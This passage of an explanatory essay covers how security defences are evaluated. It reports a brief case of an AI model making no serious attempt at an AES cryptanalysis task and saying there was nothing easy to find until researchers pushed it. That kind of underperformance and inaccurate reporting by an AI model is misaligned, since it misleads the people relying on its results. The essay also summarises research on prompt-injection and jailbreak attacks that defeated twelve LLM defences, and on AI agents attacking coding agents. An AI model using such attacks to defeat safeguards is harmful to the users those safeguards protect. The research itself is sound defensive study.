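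For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and then trained KataGo to beat it, repeating this for nine rounds. The final program could beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the program, beat it in 81 percent of games, but rarely won when the program searched further ahead. The third defence was a Go program built on a different kind of neural network, which lost 78 percent of its games to a loop attack.

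Stopping any one known attack took little computing. In the nine-round training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. However, each defence covered little beyond the attack that prompted it. A novice who has the loop trick explained to them will recognise its variations, but the program kept losing to new versions of it.

### Twelve defences for language models

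Language models face two related threats. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone else plants text in material the model will read, to make it act against its user's wishes.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers who moved on to these threats forgot what they had learned from images and went back to static tests. An earlier warning came from Zhan and colleagues, who, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), beat eight defences against prompt injection with success rates above 50 percent for each.

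Nasr and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, took on twelve defences with four families of attacker:

- **Gradient:** a program adjusts the text by estimating which changes would help, much as with images.
- **Reinforcement learning:** a language model proposes attacks, and training rewards it for the ones that do well.
- **Search:** a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attempts from a growing collection.
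- **People:** more than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The team tested each defence with only the attacks it thought most likely to work, so no defence was tested against all four attacks. Attack success rates were above 90 percent for most of the twelve defences, although most of the defences' designers had reported rates near zero.

Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which parts of the text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attacks in static tests succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both defences.

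That 1 percent needs some context. It comes from Spotlighting on a model whose developers had already trained it to resist prompt injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, an ordinary model at the time, the static attack got past Spotlighting 28 percent of the time. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Search attack success | Median attempts to first success |
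|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PromptGuard, Model Armor, Protect AI and PIGuard are filters, separate programs that try to recognise hostile text. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model still takes the same actions.

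The results for MELON also give a rough idea of how much knowing a defence's design helps an attacker. On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time without any information about MELON and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge of it. A persistent attacker could therefore do a lot of damage without knowing the design.

Defences that rely on training did no better. The MetaSecAlign paper had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96 percent of the time. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed every time.

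People were still the best attackers. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69 percent. The comparison favours people a little, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the program had a single run of up to 800 attempts. Among the people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75 percent.

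The attacks' success rate varied with the model and the defence. GPT-5 Mini resisted better than the other models. Against it, the search succeeded 75 percent of the time with no defence and 47 percent with Spotlighting. The team left out designs in which an agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted text, because the attacks would nearly always have failed in the chosen scenarios.

### Later tests and replies

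Other researchers have since found a similar, though usually smaller, gap between static and adaptive results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports tests of existing defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The best static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7 percent of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8 percent. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign again did well in the static tests but much worse against adaptive attacks, which had success rates of up to 50 percent.

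In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) gave a jailbreak attacker ten attempts at each goal. The attacker's success rates were 8 to 40 percentage points higher than in the static test. On one model, two defences had static rates of 7 and 8 percent, but with ten attempts the attacker beat the first 31 percent of the time and the second 16 percent. Someone choosing between them by the static figures could easily have picked the worse one.

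Bayoumi and colleagues also tested how much seeing the model's replies helped the attacker. On a sample of 100 goals with no defence, the static test succeeded on 33. An attacker who could try ten times but never saw a reply succeeded on 70, and one who read the replies succeeded on 72. With the researchers' own layered defence, the figures were 11, 41 and 48. Most of the increase came from repeated attempts, so a test that allows only one would miss it even if the attack were well designed.

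Some designers now attack their own defences with full knowledge of how they work. *MINE* (2026) reports that such an attacker beat its new defence against prompt injection 4.8 percent of the time with ordinary documents and 23.2 percent with long ones. In the same test, another defence, MELON, blocked attacks largely by making the model ignore the document, and the model answered fewer than one question in ten correctly. The results for the new defence are encouraging, but most of the thirteen defences broken in 2020 had also passed their designers' own adaptive tests.

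In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Keeping a few known secrets out of a reply is a much narrower goal than keeping an agent from doing harm. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls it an open question whether checks on an agent's actions would survive a strong adaptive attack.

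The newest models are harder to attack but far from immune. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found Google's Gemini 4 Argon the most robust of the models tested. The model resisted 87 percent of attacks when the attacker had 150 attempts, and 66 percent at the largest budget.

None of the designers of the twelve defences appears to have published a rebuttal of *The Attacker Moves Second*. The most serious objection to the paper concerns how much effort the attackers could spend.

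### Should the attacker have a budget?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They describe this as standard practice in security. Athalye and colleagues argued similarly in 2018 that a defence an attacker can beat in ten seconds is no more robust than one that takes one second.

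Nearly all security depends on how much effort an attack takes. Anyone who could try every key would break most ciphers, and in Kerckhoffs's time the disagreement over military ciphers was about how many hours they needed to hold out. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues that a success rate at a fixed number of attempts doesn't show how much effort the attack took, so nobody can tell whether an attacker would find it worthwhile. It proposes plotting risk against computing power instead. In its tests, the computing power needed to get a harmful answer from a single model varied up to about fivefold with the type of harm.

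*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) suggests reporting how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate, such as 90 percent. Tseng and colleagues take a similar approach with Go programs, where one of their measures of robustness is the computing power needed to train an attacker that wins.

AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025), a commentary co-written by a founder of a company that builds such defences, argues that making attacks harder is real progress. Its main example is a set of filters from Anthropic that cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The filters would have stopped most casual attackers. When Anthropic invited the public to attack the system, it held at first, but after five days four determined participants had got through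 all eight levels.

Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, but only if that amount is enormous. In cryptography, for example, an attack may need more computation than anyone can perform. They wouldn't consider a defence secure on these grounds if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could break it in a day.

Their own figures support them for automated attacks. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of attempts rose from 13 with no defence to 46 with PIGuard, the largest increase in the table. The increase understates PIGuard's effect because it leaves out the 29 percent of scenarios in which the search never succeeded. Still, each extra letter in a cipher's key multiplies the number of possible keys by 26, with almost no loss of usefulness. The attacks by Bayoumi and colleagues took only about four minutes per goal on one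 consumer graphics card.

The increase can matter more when the attackers are people. In one scenario from the competition, 11.1 percent of submissions (about 1 in 9) succeeded against an undefended model, compared with 0.4 percent (about 1 in 250) against the same model with MELON. The competition's figures are noisy, though, and in another scenario a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard than without it.

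Suppose each attempt costs the attacker *c*, succeeds with probability *p*, and brings a gain of *g* if it works. The expected cost of one success is *c*/*p*, so the attack is profitable only if *c*/*p* is less than *g*. A defence that halves *p* doubles this expected cost, which may be enough to deter a spammer, for whom *g* is small. A provider can also increase *c* by suspending accounts after failed attempts. Both measures do much less against an attacker with much to gain, or one who can practise in private on a copy of the model and then use the finished attack many times.

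Nasr and colleagues are therefore right to reject a near-zero success rate reported without a stated limit on the attacker. A designer who wants credit for increasing the effort an attack takes should state the limit in the threat model. In image research, the limit on how far an attacker could change a picture partly served this purpose. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) points out that attacks on language models have no natural equivalent, so designers have to choose a limit on attempts, time or computation. With a claim such as "fewer than 5 percent of attacks succeed within 1,000 attempts", the designer gets credit for the added effort, and an adaptive attacker can try to prove the claim wrong.

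## What a design's survival under attack shows

Suppose a designer states a protection's goal and threat model, and skilled people attack it for a year without finding a break. How strongly their failure suggests that the protection is sound depends on how likely the design was to have a flaw before any attacks were tried, and how likely the attackers were to find one if it existed.

### What an empty search is worth

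Suppose 50 of 100 designs have a flaw, and an analyst examines all 100 with a method that catches 80 percent of flawed designs. The analyst catches 40, and the other 60 designs pass. Ten of those 60 are flawed, so a design that passes still has about a 17 percent chance of having a flaw. If the method catches only 20 percent of flawed designs, the analyst catches 10, and 40 of the 90 designs that pass are flawed, or about 44 percent. The designer learns very little from a pass in this second case, because the chance of a flaw was 50 percent before the search.

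Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same results. Write *p* for the chance of a flaw before the search, and *d* for the chance that the search finds a flaw if there is one. Then:

- chance of a flaw after an empty search = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

| Chance of a flaw before the search | After an empty search with *d* = 80% | After an empty search with *d* = 20% |
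|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8% |
| 50% | 17% | 44% |
| 95% | 79% | 94% |

The bottom row may be the realistic one for a new machine-learning defence. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the defences they chose in 2020. They didn't choose at random, but 50 percent is probably still too low a starting estimate of the chance of a flaw. If the starting estimate is 95 percent, a flaw remains much more likely than not even after a good search finds nothing.

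Many failed searches are stronger evidence than one, provided that people searched in different ways. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a design has a given flaw, and ten teams each have a 20 percent chance of finding it if it exists. If their chances are independent, all ten will miss an existing flaw only 11 percent of the time, so ten failed searches lower the chance of a flaw to about 10 percent. But teams that have read the same papers and try the same methods tend to miss the same flaws. In the extreme case, their ten searches provide no more evidence than one, and the chance of a flaw falls only to 44 percent.

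In practice *d* is usually a guess, but one can estimate it by giving the searcher designs with known flaws. Schneier's blog post *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 codebreaking tasks for AI models. The five models tested broke between 65 and 86 percent of the schemes with a known practical break. If one of these models searched a design with a 50 percent chance of a flaw and found nothing, the formula would put the remaining chance of a flaw between 12 and 26 percent. That is probably too low, because the models may have read about some of the known breaks in training, and a flaw that experts have missed for years is presumably harder to find than one they have published.

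### No successes in a thousand attempts

Testers often report the number of failed attacks instead. If *n* independent random trials produce no successes, the statistical rule of three puts the true success rate below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. For a thousand trials, that is about 0.3 percent. The rule follows because, if the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which for small *r* is close to *e*^(−*rn*) and falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3.

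In one test of prompt-injection defences, program code that checked each reply let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. By the rule of three, fewer than 1 attack in 5,000 would succeed if future attacks were random draws from the same collection as the tested ones, but attackers choose their attacks.

A tester who made a million random guesses at the password checker with the timing leak, for example, would almost certainly see them all fail, and could correctly conclude that random guesses succeed less than 3 times in a million. But that bound doesn't apply to an attacker who times the replies. Another billion random guesses would lower the bound without making the timing attack any harder.

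Attackers also learn from their failures, so their attempts aren't independent. With a search program like the one Nasr and colleagues used, a later attempt can be far more likely to succeed than the first. Even a correct bound may not be low enough. If the true rate were 1 in 5,000, an attacker who made 5,000 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The rule works better where nobody is choosing the trials, for example in estimating how often ordinary customers set off a filter by accident.

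### How 69 designs fared in public

In 2016 NIST opened a competition for encryption and signature schemes that could withstand a future quantum computer. The competition is an unusually good record of how long flawed designs can survive, because the designers published their schemes and cryptographers around the world tried to break them. NIST received 82 submissions and accepted 69 as complete. Schneier (2022) recounts in *NIST's Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* that attacks forced out 25 in the first round and 8 more in the second.

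Some designs lasted much longer. Rainbow, a signature scheme, and SIKE, an encryption scheme, each survived about five years of public review before being broken. Rainbow had reached the third round when a researcher showed that a standard laptop could recover its secret key in 53 hours on average. NIST picked SIKE for a fourth round in 2022, and a few weeks later two researchers published an attack that broke it on an ordinary computer. Early accounts put the time at about an hour, while *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) puts it at about ten minutes on a single processor core.

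Bernstein also checked which of the 69 submissions had fallen by November 2023. He counted a scheme as broken only if a published attack made its smallest version easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher, and he gave schemes the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. By this measure, attackers broke:

- 21 of the 69 submissions during the first round
- 12 of the 48 survivors later on, or 25 percent
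- 10 of the 28 survivors that NIST chose for the second round, or 36 percent

These counts give rough real-world values for the formula. At least 33 of the 69 designs had a flaw, so *p* was about 48 percent. The first round found 21 of those 33, so *d* was about 64 percent, and a design that survived the round had a 25 percent chance of having a flaw. Some of the remaining designs may have flaws that nobody has found, so the true *d* was probably lower and the true risk higher.

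The schemes NIST chose did worse than the ones it passed over, of which attackers had broken only 2 in 20. Bernstein calculates that picking at random would produce such a poor result less than 1 percent of the time, though he cautions that the breaks weren't independent, since one line of attack broke four related schemes. He suggests that NIST may have favoured fast schemes and that fast schemes may be less secure. He also considers whether NIST's choice drew more attackers to the schemes it selected.

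If the second explanation is right, the other 20 schemes may look safer only because fewer people attacked them. There is now some evidence for this. Bernstein listed KINDI, one of the schemes NIST passed over, as unbroken. In 2026 an AI model working on CryptanalysisBench found an error in KINDI's published security proof and, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), produced a working attack. That would probably make KINDI the thirteenth of the 48 survivors to be broken.

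Schneier compares the competition to a demolition derby and thinks it worked, because the attacks came before anyone relied on the schemes. That is a fair defence of the process, but a scheme's survival to a late round was much weaker evidence of its security than it looked. Bernstein points out that any selection that excludes schemes already broken will have a perfect record on the day it is made.

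### HAWK

HAWK, a signature scheme, entered a later NIST competition in 2023, and by May 2026 it was one of nine candidates left in the third round. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on it that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic says HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The timeline on the HAWK team's website, *Hawk*, suggests nearly three.

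HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points, and its lattices have hundreds of dimensions. The secret key is a set of short steps that generate the whole grid. The public key describes the same grid in a way that hides those steps, and anyone who recovers an equivalent set can forge signatures.

Some of HAWK's designers had already worked out two of the main parts of the attack. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that someone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid could reduce the problem to one of at most half the size, which would halve the number of bits of security. Nobody had found a usable symmetry of that kind in HAWK. The new attack also needed an algorithm that Léo Ducas had published in 2023. Both Ducas and Pulles were on the HAWK team, according to NIST's list of submitters.

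The missing part was a way to find the symmetry from the public key. Straznickas and Weis explain in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that earlier attacks on this kind of problem had all used the same symmetry of the number system beneath the grid. Claude used a different one, which lets an attacker build a second, smaller grid from the public key alone. One of the shortest steps in this second grid reveals the hidden symmetry, from which the attacker can work out a usable key. The designers had expected an attack on the standard version, HAWK-512, to require solving a hard problem in 452 dimensions. The new attack needs only 257, and the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

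The earlier reviewers were like the ten teams who all try the same method. NIST had asked for more study of the assumption that later failed, and noted that existing techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to HAWK's number system.

Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on project management. The key idea emerged from two AI agents working in parallel. The first rejected it as infeasible, and the second found a way to make it work.

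For the smallest version, HAWK-256, Anthropic says the attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* points out that this pair isn't in the paper's main table, which gives 2⁶² and 2³⁸ on one measure of the work required and 2⁷⁴ and 2⁵² on another. The practical result, which is easier to check, is that Straznickas and Weis recovered a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on one server.

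HAWK-256 was only a weakened challenge version. For HAWK-512, the estimated work for an attack fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far more than any forger could carry out. But its designers had aimed for NIST's lowest security level, which requires breaking a scheme to be at least as hard as breaking AES-128, or about 2¹⁴³ operations. The attack is therefore a break in the sense that HAWK-512 fails to meet its stated goal.

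Anthropic told the HAWK team about the attack privately in June and published it on 28 July. The team withdrew HAWK the next day. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security, but HAWK's main attraction was that it was small and fast, and the team judged that a larger version couldn't compete.

A review lasting years may involve less searching than its length suggests. Many experts missed the attack on HAWK, though the cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that it needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of well-known tools. He argues that too few people have studied the problems behind public-key cryptography, even the older ones, for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain. A second attack on HAWK supports his argument. An anonymous paper dated 17 July, which a researcher later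 said GPT-5.6 had produced with little human guidance, reached a weaker result by a different mathematical route.

An earlier warning came in 2024, when researchers found a symmetry that violated HAWK's original security assumption. It didn't expose the secret key, and the team rewrote the assumption so that this symmetry no longer counted. The change was reasonable, but the new assumption had not survived the years of study that the old one had. Bernstein criticised a similar habit a month before the HAWK attack, in the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026). Someone had defended another lattice scheme, ML-KEM, by saying that no known attack meeting certain conditions did better than general methods. Bernstein objected that if people choose the conditions to rule out every attack they know of, "no known attack" is uninformative. In any case, a paper from February 2026 had already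 reported an attack that met the conditions.

### Seven rounds out of ten

Alongside the HAWK result, Anthropic announced a second one on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST adopted in 2001. AES scrambles data by repeating the same operation, called a round, and the common version, AES-128, has ten rounds. Cryptographers can't break all ten, so they test attacks on versions with fewer. Claude improved the best attack on seven rounds, at about the same cost as the HAWK attack.

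The improvement was modest, and the attack doesn't work on the full cipher. It runs 200 to 800 times faster than its 2013 predecessor, but the attacker still needs the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. When messages are counted as well as running time, and the attack is rebalanced accordingly, *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* puts the total work at about 2⁹⁶, down from 2⁹⁹.

AES's survival is stronger evidence than HAWK's was, partly because more people have studied it for longer and partly because they have successfully attacked weakened versions. A team that finds no flaw in the full ten rounds might just be bad at codebreaking, but one that can attack seven rounds can clearly find weaknesses in AES-like ciphers. Reduced versions also show how fast attacks are advancing. The best attacks of this kind covered seven rounds in 2013 and still do, so designers can see that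 the three-round margin isn't shrinking quickly. They couldn't see this from a test that only showed whether the full cipher was broken.

The AES work also nearly ended in failure. At first, Claude made no serious attempt and reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find" in the most-studied cipher of its kind. The researchers told it to look for new ideas, and had to repeat this when it went back to simple attacks or proposed an easier cipher. It found the main idea three days after the last prompt. If the researchers had accepted its first answer, they could have truthfully reported that one of the strongest AI models had examined AES and found no improvement, even though that search had almost no chance of finding one.

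A report that an attack failed, without further details, is therefore hard to use. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, made up of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. With this information, other people can at least roughly estimate *d*.

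An attack that appears to succeed also needs checking. Anyone can test the HAWK-256 attack by running it to see whether it recovers a key. This isn't possible for the AES attack, which nobody can run. Claude found that attack in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it before they were satisfied that it was correct.

### A failed attack that lowered confidence

A design can survive a search for flaws and still look weaker afterward. ML-KEM and ML-DSA came out of NIST's first competition and became standards for protecting data against quantum computers in 2024. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack, also found by Claude, on some of the mathematical problems behind them. The company then tried to turn it into a practical attack on the standards and failed.

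The number of operations the attack needs grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than in earlier attacks, but it starts out enormous. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The slow growth doesn't help an attacker much either, because it applies when each component of a scheme gets larger, whereas ML-KEM and ML-DSA become stronger by adding components of a fixed size.

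The standards have survived, but The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has less confidence in the long-term security of structured lattices, the type that both standards use. This seems right, because the attack exploits the same sort of structure that makes the schemes efficient. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, though it doesn't know whether the improvements will extend to the standards.

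Anthropic also searched for attacks on lattices without that structure and found no better attack for ordinary or quantum computers. It also proved results that strengthen the theory behind schemes based on these lattices. CIRG treats these findings together as meaningful evidence that the main unstructured schemes are secure. The failure to find an attack is stronger evidence than it would be alone, because the same effort did find something new about structured lattices.

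### Could the flaws run out?

Finding and fixing a design's flaws should eventually leave none if it has only a few, but fixing ten makes little difference if it has thousands. Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many flaws a design has, by a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which makes about 60 in total. Together the teams have found 50, leaving about 10. If only 2 flaws were on both lists, the same reasoning would give about 600 in total, and fixing the 68 the teams had found would barely help.

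This estimate tends to be too low because some flaws are much easier to find than others. Both teams find the easy ones, and the overlap makes the search look more complete than it is. The problem is worse when the teams have the same training and tools.

For cryptographic designs, the evidence differs by family. Bernstein describes a steady erosion in the security of lattice schemes. A 2010 paper proposed 256-dimensional lattices and estimated that breaking them would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations. Many later papers each removed a few bits of security, and a scheme descended from that proposal now uses far larger lattices. Attacks improved again in October and December 2025, after NIST had finished its standards, and there is no sign yet that researchers are running out of improvements.

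Attacks on AES have advanced much less. Green argues that this is because ciphers like AES, in which both sides share one secret key, can be deliberately messy. Their designers only need operations that are fast to apply and hard to reverse without the key. Public-key schemes also need a mathematical shortcut that works only for the owner of the secret key, and this requires a neat structure that an attacker may learn to exploit. Schneier makes the same point by quoting the wartime codebreaker Ian Cassels, who called cryptography "a mixture of mathematics and muddle". If they are right, a long record of surviving attacks is better evidence of security for a messy cipher than for a neatly structured one.

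Bernstein mentions an attempt to measure how quickly designs fail, based on the 15 submissions to the competition that produced AES. The resulting estimate was about a one-in-three chance of a public break within a year. He also describes a model in which every scheme is breakable and people will find the break if they search long enough. He isn't impressed by this model because it fits any evidence. If a scheme hasn't been broken, someone can always say that people haven't searched long enough.

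Programmers also keep adding flaws to software. The reference software for ML-KEM has needed three rounds of emergency patches for timing leaks, the same kind of flaw that defeated the password checker. The mathematics hadn't changed, and everyone involved knew about timing attacks. A count of remaining flaws applies only to one version of a program, and repairs can introduce new flaws. A formal proof can rule out a whole class of flaws for a fixed program and a narrow goal, as Anthropic and Theorem showed with crashes in their 123 libraries.

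So far, AI has mainly shown how many flaws people had missed. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview found exploitable flaws in almost every piece of software it examined, including several major cryptographic libraries. In CryptanalysisBench, each of the five models broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes with no known practical break. The largest gains have come on less-studied designs. For LEA, a standard cipher for small devices, the best previous attack on 13 of its 24 rounds required 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Claude's attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and takes under an hour on a desktop computer.

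Easier searching could eventually make survival much better evidence that a design is sound, because designers will be able to search thoroughly for flaws before they publish. Two AI systems found ways to attack HAWK within weeks of each other, which suggests that flaws like HAWK's are now fairly easy to find and that a scheme which passes the same scrutiny probably doesn't have one.

A search for flaws tests a design only against the attackers available at the time. Anthropic says that within a year, language models went from failing on the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed for years. A design that resisted every model in 2025 had therefore passed a very weak test, and one that resists the models of 2026 may face much stronger attackers before anyone replaces it.

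## Who should search for flaws, and how findings are handled

How much we can learn from a search that finds no flaws depends on who carried it out, and a system's designers are rarely the best people for the job. They often have little practice at attacking systems, and they tend to check a design against what they meant it to do. In a large system, a flaw can also come from two sensible decisions by different people, neither of whom sees the whole problem.

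Outsiders are less likely to share the designers' assumptions, and they lose nothing by finding a flaw. A designer who finds one may have to delay a release or admit a mistake. Outsiders still need to know the system well. In one of the best-documented early searches, the attackers had once helped build the system they broke into.

### The Multics evaluation

Multics was an operating system that let many people share one large computer. MIT and its partners began designing it in the mid-1960s, with security as a main goal. The US Air Force later considered it for a Pentagon computer whose users would have different security clearances.

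According to *Thirty Years Later* (2002), the Air Force first offered to work with Honeywell, the manufacturer of Multics, to make the system more secure. Honeywell declined because it thought the system was secure enough, so the Air Force set out to show that it wasn't. Paul Karger and Roger Schell, the Air Force officers who later wrote the paper, led the attack between 1972 and 1974. They had worked on Multics as students at MIT but had left the project months before anyone considered the evaluation. They knew the system but didn't have to defend it, and their employer wanted them to find flaws.

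The team had less than half of one person's time and aimed to find one flaw in the hardware, one in the software and one in the operating procedures. It tried to read or change data without the staff noticing, as a foreign agent would. It practised on an Air Force machine in Rome, New York, before attacking the one at MIT.

To test the hardware, the team ran a program that checked the protective circuits once a minute for a total of 1,100 hours over a year. No component failed, but the team found that one unusual sequence of instructions made the processor skip its check on whether a program could read or write a piece of memory. Honeywell said the error came from a modification first made to MIT's machine and then copied to every other site.

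The team found three software flaws. In one, the privileged core of Multics checked that a user was allowed to write to a given address, then looked the address up again before writing. A user could supply an address that pointed to a permitted location during the check and a protected one during the write.

The other two flaws came from changes that had seemed reasonable. To save time, the designers had moved a privileged routine out of the core to where users' programs ran. They thought this was safe because the routine checked each request, but the check was meant to catch accidental errors within the core and relied on values that a user could set. The designers had also unlocked a register, a small storage slot in the processor, that the core used. They began looking for code that depended on the lock but never finished. Karger and Schell guessed correctly that the unfinished audit had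 missed something.

The exercise took about 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time. The hardware flaw took about 60 hours to find, and the three software flaws took about two hours in total. Most of the remaining time went to confirming the flaws and building convenient tools to exploit them. Karger and Schell thought that a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience programming Multics could have done the work.

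These flaws let the team pose as any user, including the security officer, and reset the dates that showed when someone had changed a file. The team also copied the password file. A designer wrote on Multicians that the team handed him his own password on a slip of paper during a meeting at Honeywell.

Finally, the team planted a harmless change in the development copy of Multics at MIT to see whether Honeywell would distribute it. Honeywell did, and the change reached the Pentagon. The team hinted at it in their 1974 report, but nobody found it until about a year later, during an audit at General Motors. According to the account on Multicians, nobody ever discovered a back door in this model of the machine. Karger and Schell are more convincing because they name the altered routine and say they verified its delivery.

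### What Honeywell redesigned, and what it didn't

Honeywell's next machine, the 6180, moved many of the security checks from software into hardware, which removed all the flaws the team had reported. But the team briefly examined the new machine and found others, including one caused by the redesign. A highly privileged routine had two entries in the system's tables. The second entry had been harmless on the old machine, where ordinary programs used a separate table, but the new machine merged the tables, so any user could reach the routine through that entry. The team needed less than five hours to find this flaw and build a working attack.

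Honeywell also added labels for classified data and shipped them to every customer. In 1985 Multics became the first system to earn a B2 rating, the third highest level for a working system under the US government's criteria. Karger and Schell had asked for a deeper change. They wanted to rebuild Multics around a security kernel, a core that checks every access to data and is small enough to prove correct. Van Vleck (2025) says in *B2 Security Evaluation* that the existing core had about 44,000 lines of code in 1974, much of it unrelated to security. Prototypes suggested that developers could halve its size, but that the system would run noticeably slower. The Air Force stopped its work on the project in 1976.

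In 2002, Karger and Schell judged that most commercial systems were less secure than the Multics they had broken into. Multics had almost no buffer overflows, a type of memory error, for example, because its programming language and hardware made them hard to make. They thought the industry was relying too much on adding protections to finished systems and hiring hackers to test the result.

Karger and Schell called such testing "utterly useless" for detecting a trap door that opens only with a secret key. One of their own trap doors required a 72-bit key, which a tester making a billion guesses a second would need about 75,000 years, on average, to guess. People can still find a trap door by reading the code, or by noticing odd behaviour, as the auditors at General Motors did. Karger and Schell agreed that testing finds some flaws worth fixing, and Karger worked in an IBM laboratory that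 did such testing. They objected to treating a team's failure to break in as evidence that nobody could.

### The flaw hypothesis method

Searchers can do better than wait for good guesses. Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, describes the flaw hypothesis method, which he had developed in the early 1970s. A team using it works roughly as follows:

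1. **Study the system.** The team reads the design documents, learns how operators run the system, and compares it with similar ones.
2. **Generate hypotheses.** Each hypothesis is a specific guess about a possible flaw. Useful places to look include unclear parts of the design, gaps between components, past flaws in other systems, and the conditions under which the system starts up.
3. **Rank and test them.** According to ATIS's *flaw hypothesis methodology*, a glossary entry, the team ranks the guesses by how likely each flaw is to exist, how easy it would be to exploit, and how much control it would give. Weissman says most tests are thought experiments on paper, so only some need the running system.
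4. **Generalise.** The team asks what kind of mistake caused each confirmed flaw, and looks for the same mistake elsewhere.
5. **Eliminate the flaws.** Someone repairs them, though UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025), a set of course slides, notes that this usually isn't the testers' job.

The register in Multics shows how a hypothesis can come from a project's history. The team knew the designers had changed something important and hadn't finished checking the consequences, so it knew what to look for.

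The address flaw shows why the fourth step matters. MIT had independently fixed it by banning the type of address that caused it, but this didn't solve the general problem of checking an address and then looking it up again. Van Vleck reports that MIT researchers later audited the core for that kind of mistake and found at least eight more exploitable flaws. The remedy was to have the core copy what a user supplied before checking it.

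According to the UC Davis slides, the value of such a study comes from its documentation and conclusions, not from whether the testers got in.

Researchers have built a similar procedure into automated attackers. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that attacks coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Before each attack, one agent must state why the attack should work and what evidence would disprove that explanation. The system keeps an explanation only after at least three confirmations, and uses those it keeps to attack new cases, with one attempt at each. These attacks succeeded 47.0 percent of the time, compared with 32.8 percent for the best rival method.

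The explanations also helped with repairs. On one set of tests, fixing the conditions they identified cut the attack success rate by 41 percentage points, about 14 points more than the best general defence did.

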